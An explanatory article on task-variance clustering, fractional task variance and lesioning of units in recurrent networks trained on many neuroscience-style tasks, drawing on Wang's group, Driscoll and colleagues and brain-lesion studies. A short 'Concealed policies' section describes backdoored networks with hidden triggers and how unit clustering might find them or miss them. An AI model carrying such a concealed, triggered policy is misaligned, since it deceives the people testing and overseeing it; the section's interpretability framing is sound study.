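# Task-variance clustering and lesioning of units in networks trained on many tasks

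## What does it mean for units in a network to be specialized?

Task-variance clustering with lesioning is a method for studying which units an artificial neural network uses for which of the many tasks it has learned. A researcher measures how much each unit's activity varies within each task, groups units with similar patterns of variance across tasks, and then silences one group at a time to see which tasks the network fails. Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University introduced the method in a 2017 preprint, published in 2019, on networks that had learned 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give monkeys. The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* is a lay account of that work. Much of the method's logic and vocabulary comes from the older study of brain damage.

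### Units, recurrence and rules

A unit is one artificial neuron, and its activity at any moment is a single number. The unit computes this number by multiplying each incoming signal by a connection weight, adding the products and a constant called the bias, and passing the sum through an activation function. ReLU, max(0, *x*), returns zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. Softplus, log(1 + e^*x*), is a smoothed ReLU that approaches zero for very negative sums but never reaches it. Tanh ranges from −1 to +1 and flattens at both ends, so a strongly driven Tanh unit saturates, while a ReLU or Softplus unit would keep rising.

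In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output once. In a recurrent network the units feed back into one another, and the activity at each step depends on the activity at the step before:

*r*(*t*) = (1 − α) *r*(*t* − 1) + α *f*( *W r*(*t* − 1) + *U u*(*t*) + *b* )

Here *r* is the list of all the units' activities, *u* the input, *W* the weights among the units, *U* the weights from the input, *b* the biases and *f* the activation function. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly activity changes. Wang's group used α = 0.2, so each unit kept four-fifths of its previous activity at every 20-millisecond step. (The group also added a little random noise, which the formula leaves out.) The loops in *W* can sustain a pattern of activity much longer than that, which is how such a network retains information about a stimulus after it has gone. According to *Cognitive computational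 neuroscience* (2018), feedforward networks can approximate any function and recurrent networks any dynamical system.

An untrained network cannot do any of the tasks. Training consists of running trials, comparing the network's output with the correct output, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. In interleaved training, trials of all the tasks arrive in random order, so training has to find weights that work for every task. Unless the training method protects the weights that earlier tasks rely on, a network that learns one task after another tends to lose the earlier ones, because learning a new task changes those weights.

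A multitask network needs a rule input as well as a stimulus, because the same stimulus can require different responses in different tasks. For example, a flash of light on the left may call for an eye movement to the left in one task and to the right in another. In its simplest form, the rule input is a row of units, one per task, with the current task's unit set to 1 and the rest to 0. The weights stay the same across tasks and only the rule input and stimuli differ, so any division of labour in the network must come from how its weights process these inputs.

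### Responding during a task and being needed for it

Calling a unit specialized for a task may mean that it responds during that task and little during others, or that the network fails at the task without it. The first property is selectivity, which a researcher can establish by recording the unit's activity. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* uses a typical working definition, in which a unit is selective for a variable if it responds differently to different values of that variable. The second property is necessity, and testing for it requires removing the unit.

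Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, illustrates the difference between being active during a task and being necessary for it with a brain area that becomes more active while a person weighs a risky choice. The area may help to make the decision, or it may control the bodily arousal that comes with risk, such as a pounding heart. A careful design can reduce the doubt, but Fellows argues that correlational evidence can never remove it entirely, whereas studies of people with damage to the area can test whether the decision depends on it.

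Selectivity and inactivation can point to different brain areas as the important ones for a task. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* combines recordings and inactivation experiments on monkeys that judged their direction of movement by sight or by the sense of balance. Neurons in one area, VIP, tracked the animals' choices considerably more closely than neurons in another, MSTd. Yet silencing VIP produced no significant change in the monkeys' judgements, while silencing MSTd with a nearly identical procedure impaired them substantially.

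Whether a unit is necessary depends on what else is available to do its job. Neurons in the parietal area LIP track the accumulated evidence while a monkey makes a decision, but earlier attempts to silence LIP had given conflicting results. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced it in one hemisphere of four monkeys and tracked the effect across trials. At first all four animals avoided choices on the side opposite the silenced tissue. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the five-hundredth, though the tissue was still silent. Evidently other neurons had taken over. An experimenter who looked only at the later trials would have wrongly concluded that LIP contributes nothing. A trained network with fixed weights cannot relearn during an experiment,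 so its lesions are somewhat easier to interpret than a monkey's, but their effects still depend partly on what the remaining units can do.

### Double dissociation

Suppose a stroke leaves a patient barely able to speak but well able to understand speech. This alone doesn't show that the damaged area is specialized for speaking, because speaking may simply be the harder ability and so the first to suffer from damage almost anywhere. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, speaks fluently but understands little. If speaking were merely harder, this patient should have lost it too. In the textbook version, the first patient's injury is in Broca's area, towards the front of the brain, and the second's is in Wernicke's area, further back, although the real anatomy is less clear-cut.

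Neurologists call it a double dissociation when one lesion impairs function A and spares B, while another impairs B and spares A. The French physician Bouillaud stated the principle in 1825, and Hans-Lukas Teuber named it in 1955, arguing that proof of localization required it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, still describe it as the gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery, and point out that researchers usually use selectivity as a proxy.

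Specialization can be tested more thoroughly in an artificial network than in a brain. Neurologists have to wait for strokes, and the damage from a stroke doesn't follow functional boundaries. A researcher with a trained network can silence any set of units, run every task, restore the units and try another set. As with brains, the test is to find one set of units whose loss ruins only task A and another whose loss ruins only task B.

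### Mixed selectivity

The search for specialized units assumes that they exist, which is far from obvious in brains. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) classifies neurons by how they respond to statistically independent variables, such as a cue and its context. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to the cue alone. A neuron has linear mixed selectivity if its activity is a weighted sum of cue and context. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if no weighted sum describes its activity, as when it fires only for a particular cue in a particular context.

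Nonlinear mixing is useful because it makes hard problems easy for whatever reads out the neurons. Suppose the cue *s* and the context *c* are each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is "yes" when they match. Comparing a weighted sum of *s* and *c* with a threshold cannot get all four cases right. But if we add a neuron that fires only when both are 1, its output is *sc*, and the sum 1 − *s* − *c* + 2*sc* gives 1 for the matching cases and 0 for the others. A population with many different mixtures can support many such rules at once. According to Tye and colleagues, the drawback is a reduced ability to exploit regularities and generalize to new situations.

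Pure selectivity has been described as more of an exception than the rule in the cortex, found mostly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) reported that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for flexible behaviour, respond to mixtures of task features. A newer analysis of 43 regions of the mouse cortex found no distinct functional groups among the neurons within a region, except in the primary sensory areas, though groups did emerge when the researchers compared whole regions (The Transmitter, *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*). Part of the older evidence for specialized neurons may reflect how people collected it. Stefano Fusi, one of the researchers, said in an announcement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute (2026) that the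 field had spent decades discarding neurons whose responses it could not understand. Other neuroscientists still defend specialized neurons, and the analysis used mice doing a single task, so it doesn't show what the same neurons would do across several.

A unit in a multitask network may respond to both colour and direction, yet do so in only one task out of 20. Such a unit has mixed selectivity for the variables but is specialized for that task. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that about a fifth of the units in its recurrent network responded to both the rule and the stimulus. Finding mixed selectivity like this within a task does not settle whether the units divide by task.

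### Clustered or not, compositional or not

Wang's group asked whether a multitask network is clustered, with groups of units that each serve their own subset of tasks, and whether it is compositional, with tasks built from parts that recur in other tasks. *Cognitive Control* explains compositionality with the example of making coffee, which breaks down into steps such as measuring the grounds and filling a carafe with water. Some of these steps can be reused in a different arrangement to make tea. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* gives an example closer to laboratory tasks. A person who can already move their eyes toward a cue quickly learns to move them the opposite way by adding an "anti" component to what they know.

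Each of the two questions has two possible answers, which gives four possibilities. For example, a network might learn four tasks: look toward a light, look toward it after a delay, look away from it, and look away after a delay. The table gives invented average activities for a few typical units in this network, leaving out the units for seeing and moving that all four tasks share.

| Organization | Toward | Toward, delayed | Away | Away, delayed |
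|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered, not compositional | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Clustered and compositional | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Compositional, not clustered | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Neither | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) |

In the top row every task has private units, so the network has in effect learned memory separately for each delayed task. In the next row one unit handles memory and the other reverses the direction, and the delayed "away" task uses both. Because the tasks share these units, adding the activity for "toward, delayed" to that for "away" and subtracting that for "toward" gives (1, 1), the activity for "away, delayed". Wang's group found that some networks could follow instructions combined in this way. In the Simons Foundation's example, a network given the rules "go left" plus "wait and go right"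 minus "go right" performs "wait and go left".

The third row comes from mixing the two units of the row above. One new unit carries twice the memory signal plus the reversal signal, the other carries the memory signal plus twice the reversal signal, and further units would mix them in other proportions. The arithmetic still works, since (2, 1) + (1, 2) − (0, 0) = (3, 3), but neither unit is specific to one process any more. Silencing the memory unit in the second row would stop both delayed tasks and leave the others unaffected, whereas silencing either unit in the third row would disturb every task except the simplest. Even the arithmetic fails in the bottom row, where it gives (4, 2) but the network has (1, 1).

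Real systems come close to several of these cases. A network with random internal connections, known as a reservoir, is the natural candidate for the bottom row. In the reservoir described in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, about 99.9% of 1,000 units showed mixed selectivity. A likely case of composition without clusters comes from *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, in which Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to switch between three tasks, one of which combined the colour judgement of the second with the eye movements of the third. A classifier trained to decode colour from prefrontal activity in one colour task also worked in the other, so the tasks shared a pattern of activity for colour, although individual neurons responded to several variables at once. This is evidence only of selectivity,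 because decoding doesn't test what happens when neurons are silenced. The networks that Wang's group trained on interleaved tasks did develop clusters of units, each of which served a subset of the tasks.

Theory as well as experiment can address why training should favour one arrangement over another. Beiran, Marschall and colleagues (2026), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for multi-tasking*, argue that interference between tasks often prevents one circuit from performing several. As a way around this, they propose a model of "task barcodes" that describes how selective a population of neurons is for each task.

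### Concealed policies

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A concealed policy is one that a network follows only in some conditions and does not show in ordinary tests. For example, a network might answer every test question correctly and give wrong answers only when a particular date appears in its input. If somebody planted this behaviour, with the date as its trigger, it is a backdoor. This network can give the same answers as one without the concealed policy on any test that leaves out the date, which is why people want to look inside it.

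Specialized units might help researchers find a hidden policy in a network. Such a policy resembles an additional task, and the condition that triggers it resembles a rule input. If training gives separate tasks separate units, it might also give a hidden policy its own units, and a researcher who found them could disable the policy without harming the network's other abilities. But if the network builds the policy from parts it also uses for other tasks, or spreads it across all its units, there may be no separate group to find.

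## How are units measured and grouped by task variance?

Grouping units by task requires a measure of how much each unit takes part in each task. Yang, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Clustering and compositionality of task representations in a neural network*, the preprint that introduced the method, used the variance of a unit's activity across stimuli. This variance is zero if the unit's activity is the same for every stimulus, and it increases the more the activity differs between stimuli. Average activity is a poor measure because a unit can stay strongly active throughout a task without reacting to anything that happens in it.

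### Task variance

The calculation uses a trained network with fixed weights. The networks of Wang's group had 256 recurrent units and received stimuli in two modalities, which one can think of as motion and colour. Each stimulus had a direction between 0 and 360 degrees and a strength. For each task, the group ran the network on many trials that covered the possible stimuli. In the decision-making tasks, for instance, the network must respond toward the stronger of two stimuli, so the trials varied both the directions and the difference in strength. The group also turned off the random noise that each recurrent unit receives during training, so that random changes in a unit's activity would not be mistaken for responses to the stimuli.

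Let *r*(*j*, *t*) be the unit's activity at time *t* of trial *j*, and let *m*(*t*) be its average at that time over all the trials of the task. The unit's task variance (TV) for task A is

TV(A) = average over all *j* and *t* of [ *r*(*j*, *t*) − *m*(*t*) ]²

Task variance (TV) measures how much a unit's activity differs between trials at the same moment, averaged over moments. Suppose there are only two stimuli and two moments. A unit's activity is 0.5 and then 1.0 with the first stimulus, and 0.5 and then 0.2 with the second. At the first moment, the variance across stimuli is 0. At the second, the mean is 0.6 and both values are 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16. The TV is the average of 0 and 0.16, which is 0.08. A unit whose activity rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with either stimulus changes more over time, but its TV is 0 because its activity at each moment is the same for both stimuli.

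The average over time leaves out the fixation period at the start of each trial, because no stimulus has appeared yet to make the activity vary.

TV doesn't depend on how a unit encodes the stimulus. A unit that is most active for leftward stimuli can have the same TV as one that is most active for rightward stimuli, and the two can end up in the same cluster although their connections differ. The measure was designed this way so that it works for tasks that have little in common. A unit that only drives the movement also has a positive TV, because the correct response depends on the stimulus.

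Noise in an animal's brain can't be turned off, so when Wang's group computed TVs from recordings of two monkeys, they first averaged each neuron's firing over the trials of a condition. They also reduced the experiment's 36 conditions to 4 because the estimates would otherwise have been too noisy. To see how much noise remained, they shuffled the trial labels and computed the TVs again. The shuffled values would have been close to zero if little noise had remained.

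### From task variance to clusters

With 20 tasks, each unit has 20 task variances. Wang's group dropped every unit whose task variances summed to less than 0.001, reasoning that such units mostly carry injected noise. The exact threshold made little difference to the results.

They then divided each unit's TVs by the largest of them, so that every unit has a maximum of 1. For example, a unit with TVs of 0.20, 0.02 and 0 on tasks A, B and C has scaled values of 1, 0.1 and 0. A second unit, with TVs of 0.002, 0.0002 and 0, has the same scaled values and clears the threshold, although its activity swings only a tenth as far. Scaling lets units with the same pattern be grouped together, but the resulting map no longer shows which units respond strongly and which barely respond.

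Variance grows with the square of the swing in activity, so the first unit's TV for task B is only a tenth of its TV for task A, even though its activity swings almost a third as far in B as in A. A map of TVs therefore makes units look somewhat more specialized than a map of standard deviations would.

A scaled list is a point in a space with 20 dimensions, and units that vary in the same tasks lie close together in it. To divide the points into clusters, the group used the k-means algorithm. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The algorithm cannot find *k* by itself, so the group ran it for every *k* from 2 to 30 and compared the results by their silhouette scores. For a given unit, let *d*₁ be its average distance to the other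 units in its own cluster, and *d*₂ its average distance to the units in the nearest other cluster. The unit's silhouette is

*s* = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / max(*d*₁, *d*₂)

When the unit is closer to its own cluster, this equals 1 − *d*₁/*d*₂. For example, suppose one cluster has units with scaled lists (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0), and another has units with (0, 0.1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The first unit is 0.1 away from its companion and about 1.42 away from the other two, so its silhouette is about 0.93. A unit halfway between two clusters would have a silhouette of 0, and a misplaced one would have a negative silhouette. The clustering's score is the average silhouette over all units, and the researchers kept the *k* with the highest score.

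This gave about 10 clusters in the preprint's example network and about 15 in the network described in the published version. One of the preprint's clusters varied mainly in the "anti" tasks, which require a response away from the stimulus. Two more varied mainly in decisions about the first and the second modality. Another varied when the network compared two stimuli, whether they were simultaneous or separated by a delay, so Yang and colleagues suggest that decision-making and this kind of working memory share units. The clusters evidently correspond to processes that several tasks need rather than to single tasks.

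The number of clusters is weak evidence by itself that units form groups. A silhouette requires at least two clusters, so the procedure always reports at least two, even when the units form one featureless cloud. Other methods test for grouping more directly. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes each neuron from two brain areas, the medial prefrontal and the posterior parietal cortex, by its responses to four types of trial in four periods, 16 numbers in all. It then compares the neurons' spread in this space with that of a random Gaussian population, which has no clumps. Both areas differed from the random population (*p* < 0.001). This is evidence against random mixing, but it doesn't determine how many groups there are.

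Later studies have changed the method in ways that also affect the number of clusters. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* uses networks that learned five tasks. It computes task variance only while the stimuli are present, tries between 2 and 20 clusters, and clusters excitatory and inhibitory units separately. A representative network had three excitatory clusters and two inhibitory ones. The exact value of *k* is less informative than the pattern that recurred across networks. The best number differed a little from network to network, but every network had a shared cluster that was active in all the tasks and others that varied mainly in one or two.

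### Comparing two tasks

A map of all the units and all the tasks is hard to use for a close comparison of two tasks. For this purpose Yang and colleagues defined the fractional task variance (FTV) of a unit:

FTV(A, B) = [ TV(A) − TV(B) ] / [ TV(A) + TV(B) ]

FTV(A, B) ranges from −1, for a unit that varies only in task B, to +1, for one that varies only in task A. The unit with TVs of 0.20, 0.02 and 0 in tasks A, B and C has an FTV(A, B) of 0.18/0.22, or 0.82. Its FTV(A, C) is 1. Its FTV(B, C) is also 1, although the unit hardly varies in task B, because dividing by the sum of the two TVs removes the size of the response, just as scaling does.

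Intermediate values are easier to judge as ratios. A unit whose activity swings twice as far in A as in B has four times the variance and an FTV of 0.6. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialized if its FTV is above 0.5 or below −0.5. At that point one TV is more than three times the other, so the unit's activity swings more than about 1.7 times as far in one task as in the other.

Twenty tasks make 190 pairs. For each pair, Wang's group drew a histogram of the FTVs of all units that were active in at least one of the two tasks, and informally sorted the histograms into five typical shapes. Their examples involve seven tasks:

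- Anti: respond in the direction opposite to a single stimulus.
- DM 1: respond toward the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli in modality 1.
- Dly DM 1: make the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli.
- Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2: make the comparison when the stimuli appear in both modalities, using only modality 1 or only modality 2.
- DMC and DNMC: after two stimuli in succession, respond only if their directions belong to the same half of the circle (DMC) or only if they do not (DNMC).

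| Shape | Pair of tasks | Histogram of FTVs | Suggested use of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Anti, DM 1 | Peaks at both ends, few units between | Different units for each task |
| Inclusive | Dly DM 1, DM 1 | Strongly skewed to one side | Dly DM 1 uses the units of DM 1 and others besides |
| Mixed | DM 1, Ctx DM 1 | One broad hump around 0 | Overlapping units, in varying proportions |
| Disjoint-equal | Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2 | Peaks at both ends and at 0 | A private group for each task and a third group shared equally |
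| Disjoint-mixed | DMC, DNMC | Many units at the ends, the rest spread between | Private groups, and other units mixed between the tasks |

Most of these relationships make sense given what the tasks require. Anti requires reversing a response, which has little to do with comparing stimulus strengths in DM 1, and the histogram for this pair has two separate peaks. Dly DM 1 requires a comparison plus memory across a delay, and every unit that varied in DM 1 also varied in Dly DM 1. The shape of the Anti and DM 1 histogram was also stable, with one network's histogram closely matching the average of 20 independently trained networks.

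An FTV of 0, in the middle of the histogram, means that a unit's activity varies equally in both tasks. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), which compares the working memory of people and AI models, describes such a unit as equally active in both, which is not strictly correct. If a unit's activity ranges from 0 to 1 in task A and from 4 to 5 in task B, in the same way across the stimuli, its FTV is 0 even though it is far more active in B. A unit with an FTV of 0 can also respond differently in the two tasks, for example by preferring leftward stimuli in one and rightward stimuli in the other.

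### Rotating the axes

TV and FTV describe single units, so they depend on which directions in the space of all activities count as the axes. Suppose unit 1 varies only in task A and unit 2 varies only in task B, each with a variance of *v*. Their FTVs are +1 and −1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which replaces the activities *x*₁ and *x*₂ with two mixtures:

*y*₁ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2  and  *y*₂ = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/√2

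Only *x*₁ varies in task A and only *x*₂ varies in task B, so each mixture has a variance of *v*/2 in both tasks, and both FTVs are now zero. The rotation loses no information, because *y*₁ and *y*₂ determine *x*₁ and *x*₂. The two tasks still move the activity along perpendicular lines, but those lines no longer coincide with the axes.

Smaller rotations change the FTVs less. If the axes turn by an angle θ, the two FTVs become cos 2θ and −cos 2θ. At 10 degrees they are still 0.94 and −0.94, and at 30 degrees they are 0.5 and −0.5.

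Wang's group used this dependence to build a baseline. They multiplied the activities of a whole network by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates and reflects the space of activities, and then computed the TVs and FTVs of the resulting mixtures. This step preserves the overall geometry of the activity, but the distributions of FTVs were clearly different from the originals. The peaks in the original histograms therefore depend on the activity lining up with individual units as well as on its geometry.

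Averaged over all possible rotations, each mixture's TV for a given task equals the mean of the original units' TVs. In any one rotation, the mixtures' TVs scatter around this mean, and they scatter more widely if the network's activity occupies only a few directions. A rotated histogram can therefore be quite broad, so it is a fairer baseline for a real histogram than a single spike at zero. The rotated activities also might not be possible in any network that could have learned the tasks. For example, some mixtures may have negative activity, which Softplus units never do.

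In an FTV distribution, peaks at −1 and +1 are good evidence that different units respond to the two tasks. A hump around 0 is harder to interpret, because the tasks may share everything or the network may separate them along directions that span multiple units.

Saha and colleagues use Anti and DM 1 to illustrate the problem in networks that learned 11 of the tasks. In Softplus networks, the absolute value of the FTV was 0.74 (presumably an average over units), and 74% of the units met their criterion for specialization. In Tanh networks, the figures were 0.39 and 30%. Saha and colleagues argue that a network without specialized units can still have modules that are "simply rotated off the coordinate axes". Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo had already drawn a similar conclusion in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. In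 their view, Tanh networks have clusters that do not line up with the units, so the original method cannot identify them.

### Units that the measure leaves out

The TV threshold removes units whose activity doesn't depend on the stimulus, although the network might well fail without them. A unit that switches on for one rule and then stays at the same level for every stimulus has zero TV in every task, but it could turn on all the other units needed for its task. A unit that only tracks the time since the trial began also has zero TV in every task.

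Yang and colleagues note that most units in their network responded strongly to the rule and to other aspects of the tasks. An "anti" unit, for example, became highly active only when the stimulus lay in its preferred direction during an anti task, which gave it a high TV in those tasks. Units that signal only the rule may therefore be rare in such networks, but the map of TVs cannot confirm this because it excludes such units.

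One way to include such units is to vary more than the stimuli. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) uses a network that follows instructions about sequences of images, and computes each unit's variance across both instructions and images. If the instructions within a task differ, a unit that responds only to the instruction has a positive TV. However, the TV then no longer separates responses to the instruction from responses to the images.

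A unit's task variance reflects only the conditions that the researcher runs. A unit that responds only to one unusual input looks inactive if no trial contains that input, so a search based on task variance can miss the units behind a concealed policy.

TV averages a unit's variance over the trial, so it can hide differences in timing. Suppose a unit's variance across stimuli is 0.20 during a quarter of the trial and zero for the rest. Its TV is 0.05, the same as that of a unit with a steady variance of 0.05, though the two probably do different things. Saha and colleagues avoid this averaging by taking the variance only at the last moment of the stimulus, but their version misses units that vary only earlier or later. The 2017 preprint instead computes a separate variance for each period of the trial. This revealed a cluster that varied during the response but not during the stimulus, and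 that presumably helps to generate the response.

### Measuring each period of a task separately

Driscoll and colleagues based their whole analysis on such periods, which are stretches of a trial during which the inputs stay constant. In a typical memory task, the network first receives only the rule, then a stimulus, then only the rule again while it has to remember the stimulus, and finally the signal to respond. Within each period, the network's activity follows one fixed set of dynamics. When an input changes, the dynamics change too, and the network may then rely on different units. Averaging over the whole task makes these differences harder to see.

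Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 of the original 20 tasks, because their simplified stimulus inputs ruled out the other five. They turned the noise off and computed each unit's variance across stimuli separately for every period of every task, then divided each unit's variances by the largest of them. They computed variance through time instead of averaging it across time, because they were interested in dynamics rather than static responses. This produced a table with a column for each unit and a row for each period of each task.

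Driscoll and colleagues sorted both the rows and the columns with a hierarchical method instead of k-means. Ward's algorithm starts with each unit in its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, until one cluster is left. The mergers form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of clusters. Driscoll and colleagues chose the cut with the highest silhouette score among solutions with 3 to 40 clusters. They used a tree because the computations appeared to be nested. The first split separated stimulus computations from response computations, and later splits separated more similar computations, such as responding toward a stimulus and responding away from it.

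The finer table shows divisions that a TV for the whole task would hide. For example, different clusters varied during the response depending on whether the network had to respond immediately to new information or from memory. But the number of clusters depends partly on judgement. Driscoll and colleagues call the threshold for cutting the tree arbitrary, and for two of their lesions they combined neighbouring clusters from the same branch.

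They also explain why variance should indicate a unit's usefulness. Their training procedure penalized high activity, so a unit that was active despite the penalty was likely to be helping with some task. Without such a penalty, a unit could have an equally high TV by following the stimulus closely while contributing nothing to the response.

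## What is lost when a cluster of units is lesioned?

A researcher has to remove a cluster to find out whether it contributes to a task or only responds to the task's stimuli. Wang's group lesioned a unit by setting all its outgoing weights to zero, both to other recurrent units and to output units. A lesioned unit still receives input and is still active, but its activity no longer affects the rest of the network.

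### Lesions in the 20-task network

The main experiment used a network of 256 Softplus units that had learned 20 interleaved tasks. The tasks belong to five families:

| Family | Tasks | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go, RT Go, Dly Go | Respond toward a stimulus: on a signal, as soon as the stimulus appears, or after a delay without it |
| Anti | Anti, RT Anti, Dly Anti | The same, but respond in the opposite direction |
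| Decision-making | DM 1, DM 2, Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2, MultSen DM | Respond toward the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli, judging by one modality or by both together |
| Delayed decision-making | Dly DM 1, Dly DM 2, Ctx Dly DM 1, Ctx Dly DM 2, MultSen Dly DM | Make the same comparisons when a delay separates the two stimuli |
| Matching | DMS, DNMS, DMC, DNMC | Respond to the second of two stimuli only if its direction, or its half of the circle, matches the first (or only if it does not) |

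In most tasks the network must withhold its response until a fixation signal turns off. A trial counts as correct only if the network waits when it should and then responds within 36 degrees of the right direction. A response in a random direction would fall within that range one time in five.

The group silenced one cluster at a time and tested the network on all 20 tasks after each lesion. They reported about 15 clusters but labelled only 12 in the figure that maps the clusters and their lesions. In that figure, cluster 3 is the cluster for the Anti tasks, and clusters 5 and 6 are those for decisions in the first and second modality, respectively. Clusters 5 and 6 show a particularly clean double dissociation, because DM 1 and DM 2 are the same task in different modalities and should be about equally hard.

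Cluster 8 serves both simultaneous and delayed comparisons. This overlap makes sense because even simultaneous comparisons seem to require memory. The stimuli are noisy, and the network was more accurate when they lasted longer, so it was evidently adding up evidence over time, which requires storing a running total.

Lesioning a cluster impaired a set of tasks that shared a computation, as the task variances had suggested. A single task could also draw on several clusters, so lesions to different clusters could each impair it. Wang's group described one example network in detail and reported that other networks trained with the same settings showed the same pattern.

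### The circuit for context-dependent decisions

A lesion shows that a task needs a group of units but not what the group does. Wang's lab also traced the connections between the groups of units for one pair of tasks.

The two tasks are Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2. Suppose the left stimulus is stronger in motion and the right one is stronger in colour. If motion is the first modality, the network must respond to the left in Ctx DM 1 and to the right in Ctx DM 2.

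A network can get about 75% of trials right on these tasks by ignoring the rule and adding the two modalities together. The evidence in the two modalities is independent, so they favour the same side in half of the trials, and the sum is then correct. In the other half they conflict, and the sum follows the stronger one, which is the relevant one about half the time, adding another 25%. Networks tended to get stuck at this solution, so the researchers trained these two tasks five times as often as the others.

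Most of the units that took part in the two tasks fell into three groups according to how their variance divided between them. Group 1 varied almost only in Ctx DM 1, group 2 almost only in Ctx DM 2, and group 12 (read "one-two") about equally in both. The published cut-offs are an FTV above 0.9 for group 1, below 0.1 for group 2, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for group 12. These numbers cannot refer to the FTV as the same paper defines it, which runs from −1 to +1. On that scale, a unit that varied equally in both tasks would have an FTV of 0 and would land in group 2. The cut-offs do make sense for the simple fraction

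φ = TV(Ctx DM 1) / [ TV(Ctx DM 1) + TV(Ctx DM 2) ] = (1 + FTV) / 2

which runs from 0 to 1, as does the axis of the group's own histogram. Converted to the FTV, the cut-offs are above 0.8, below −0.8, and between −0.2 and 0.2. A group 1 unit therefore has at least nine times as much variance in the first task as in the second, and the two variances of a group 12 unit differ by a factor of 1.5 at most.

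Lesioning all the units of group 1 together left the network unable to perform Ctx DM 1, but its performance on Ctx DM 2 and the other decision tasks remained intact. Lesioning group 2 had the same effect with Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 swapped. Lesioning group 12 impaired performance on all five tasks in the decision-making family.

The connection weights explain this pattern. Inputs from the first modality project strongly to group 1 and not to group 2. Each of these two groups excites itself, inhibits the other and excites group 12. The rule input for Ctx DM 2 inhibits group 1, and the rule input for Ctx DM 1 inhibits group 2. In Ctx DM 1, then, the rule silences group 2, group 1 passes on the evidence from the first modality, and group 12 makes the decision. (To see these connections, the group compared only units whose preferred directions lay within 30 degrees of each other. An average over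 all pairs would have mixed in many connections between units with different preferences.)

Without group 1, the network failed at Ctx DM 1 but could still do DM 1, which also depends on the first modality. So group 1 is not simply the network's channel for that modality. Group 12 also receives direct input from both modalities. In DM 1 the second modality is empty, so group 12 is presumably sufficient without group 1, whereas in Ctx DM 1 the network has to favour the relevant modality over the distracting one.

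### Fixed points and dynamical motifs

Driscoll and colleagues tried to explain why the damage from a lesion stays confined, even though every unit in these networks can connect to every other and nothing in the training rewards separate groups.

Their explanation relies on fixed points. The activities of all *N* units at one moment form a point in a space with *N* dimensions, called the state of the network. While the inputs stay constant, and leaving out noise, each state leads to a definite next state. A fixed point is a state that leads to itself. In the notation used earlier, a fixed point *r*\* satisfies

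*r*\* = *f*( *W r*\* + *U u* + *b* )

The equation contains the input *u*, so a network with the same weights can have different fixed points under different rules and stimuli. Driscoll and colleagues therefore analysed each period of a task separately. They also treated states as fixed points if they move very slowly compared with the length of a trial, because such states barely change over a few seconds.

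If all small displacements from a fixed point shrink, the state settles there. If displacements grow in some direction, the state moves away in that direction, and a network can use such a point to push the state to one side or the other of a decision boundary. A ring attractor is a closed loop of fixed points. Displacements away from the ring shrink, while displacements along it neither shrink nor grow, so the state can rest anywhere on the ring and its position can store an angle. A dynamical motif is a structure of this kind, together with the dynamics around it, that carries out a computation.

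A network trained only on the MemoryPro task shows how a motif works. In this task, the network receives a stimulus, stores its direction during a delay, and then responds in that direction.

1. Before the stimulus, the state rests at a fixed point in the centre of a ring.
2. The stimulus pushes the state away from the centre, toward a point that depends on the stimulus's direction.
3. When the stimulus disappears, the state settles on the ring and stays there. The ring lies in directions that the output weights ignore, so the network can remember without responding.
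4. When the fixation signal goes off, the ring rotates into directions that the output weights read, and the position on the ring becomes a response.

The network receives the same inputs before the stimulus and during the delay, so it has the same fixed points both times. It behaves differently in each period because its state starts from a different place.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two periods or two tasks use the same ring by gradually changing one input, *u*₁, into the other, *u*₂. They computed the fixed points for the mixture (1 − *q*) *u*₁ + *q u*₂ as *q* rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If the relevant fixed points move smoothly and keep the same stability, the two inputs share a motif. If a fixed point jumps or changes from stable to unstable, the motifs are different along that path. Another path between the same inputs might still connect the motifs, so the test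 is better at showing that motifs are shared than that they are separate.

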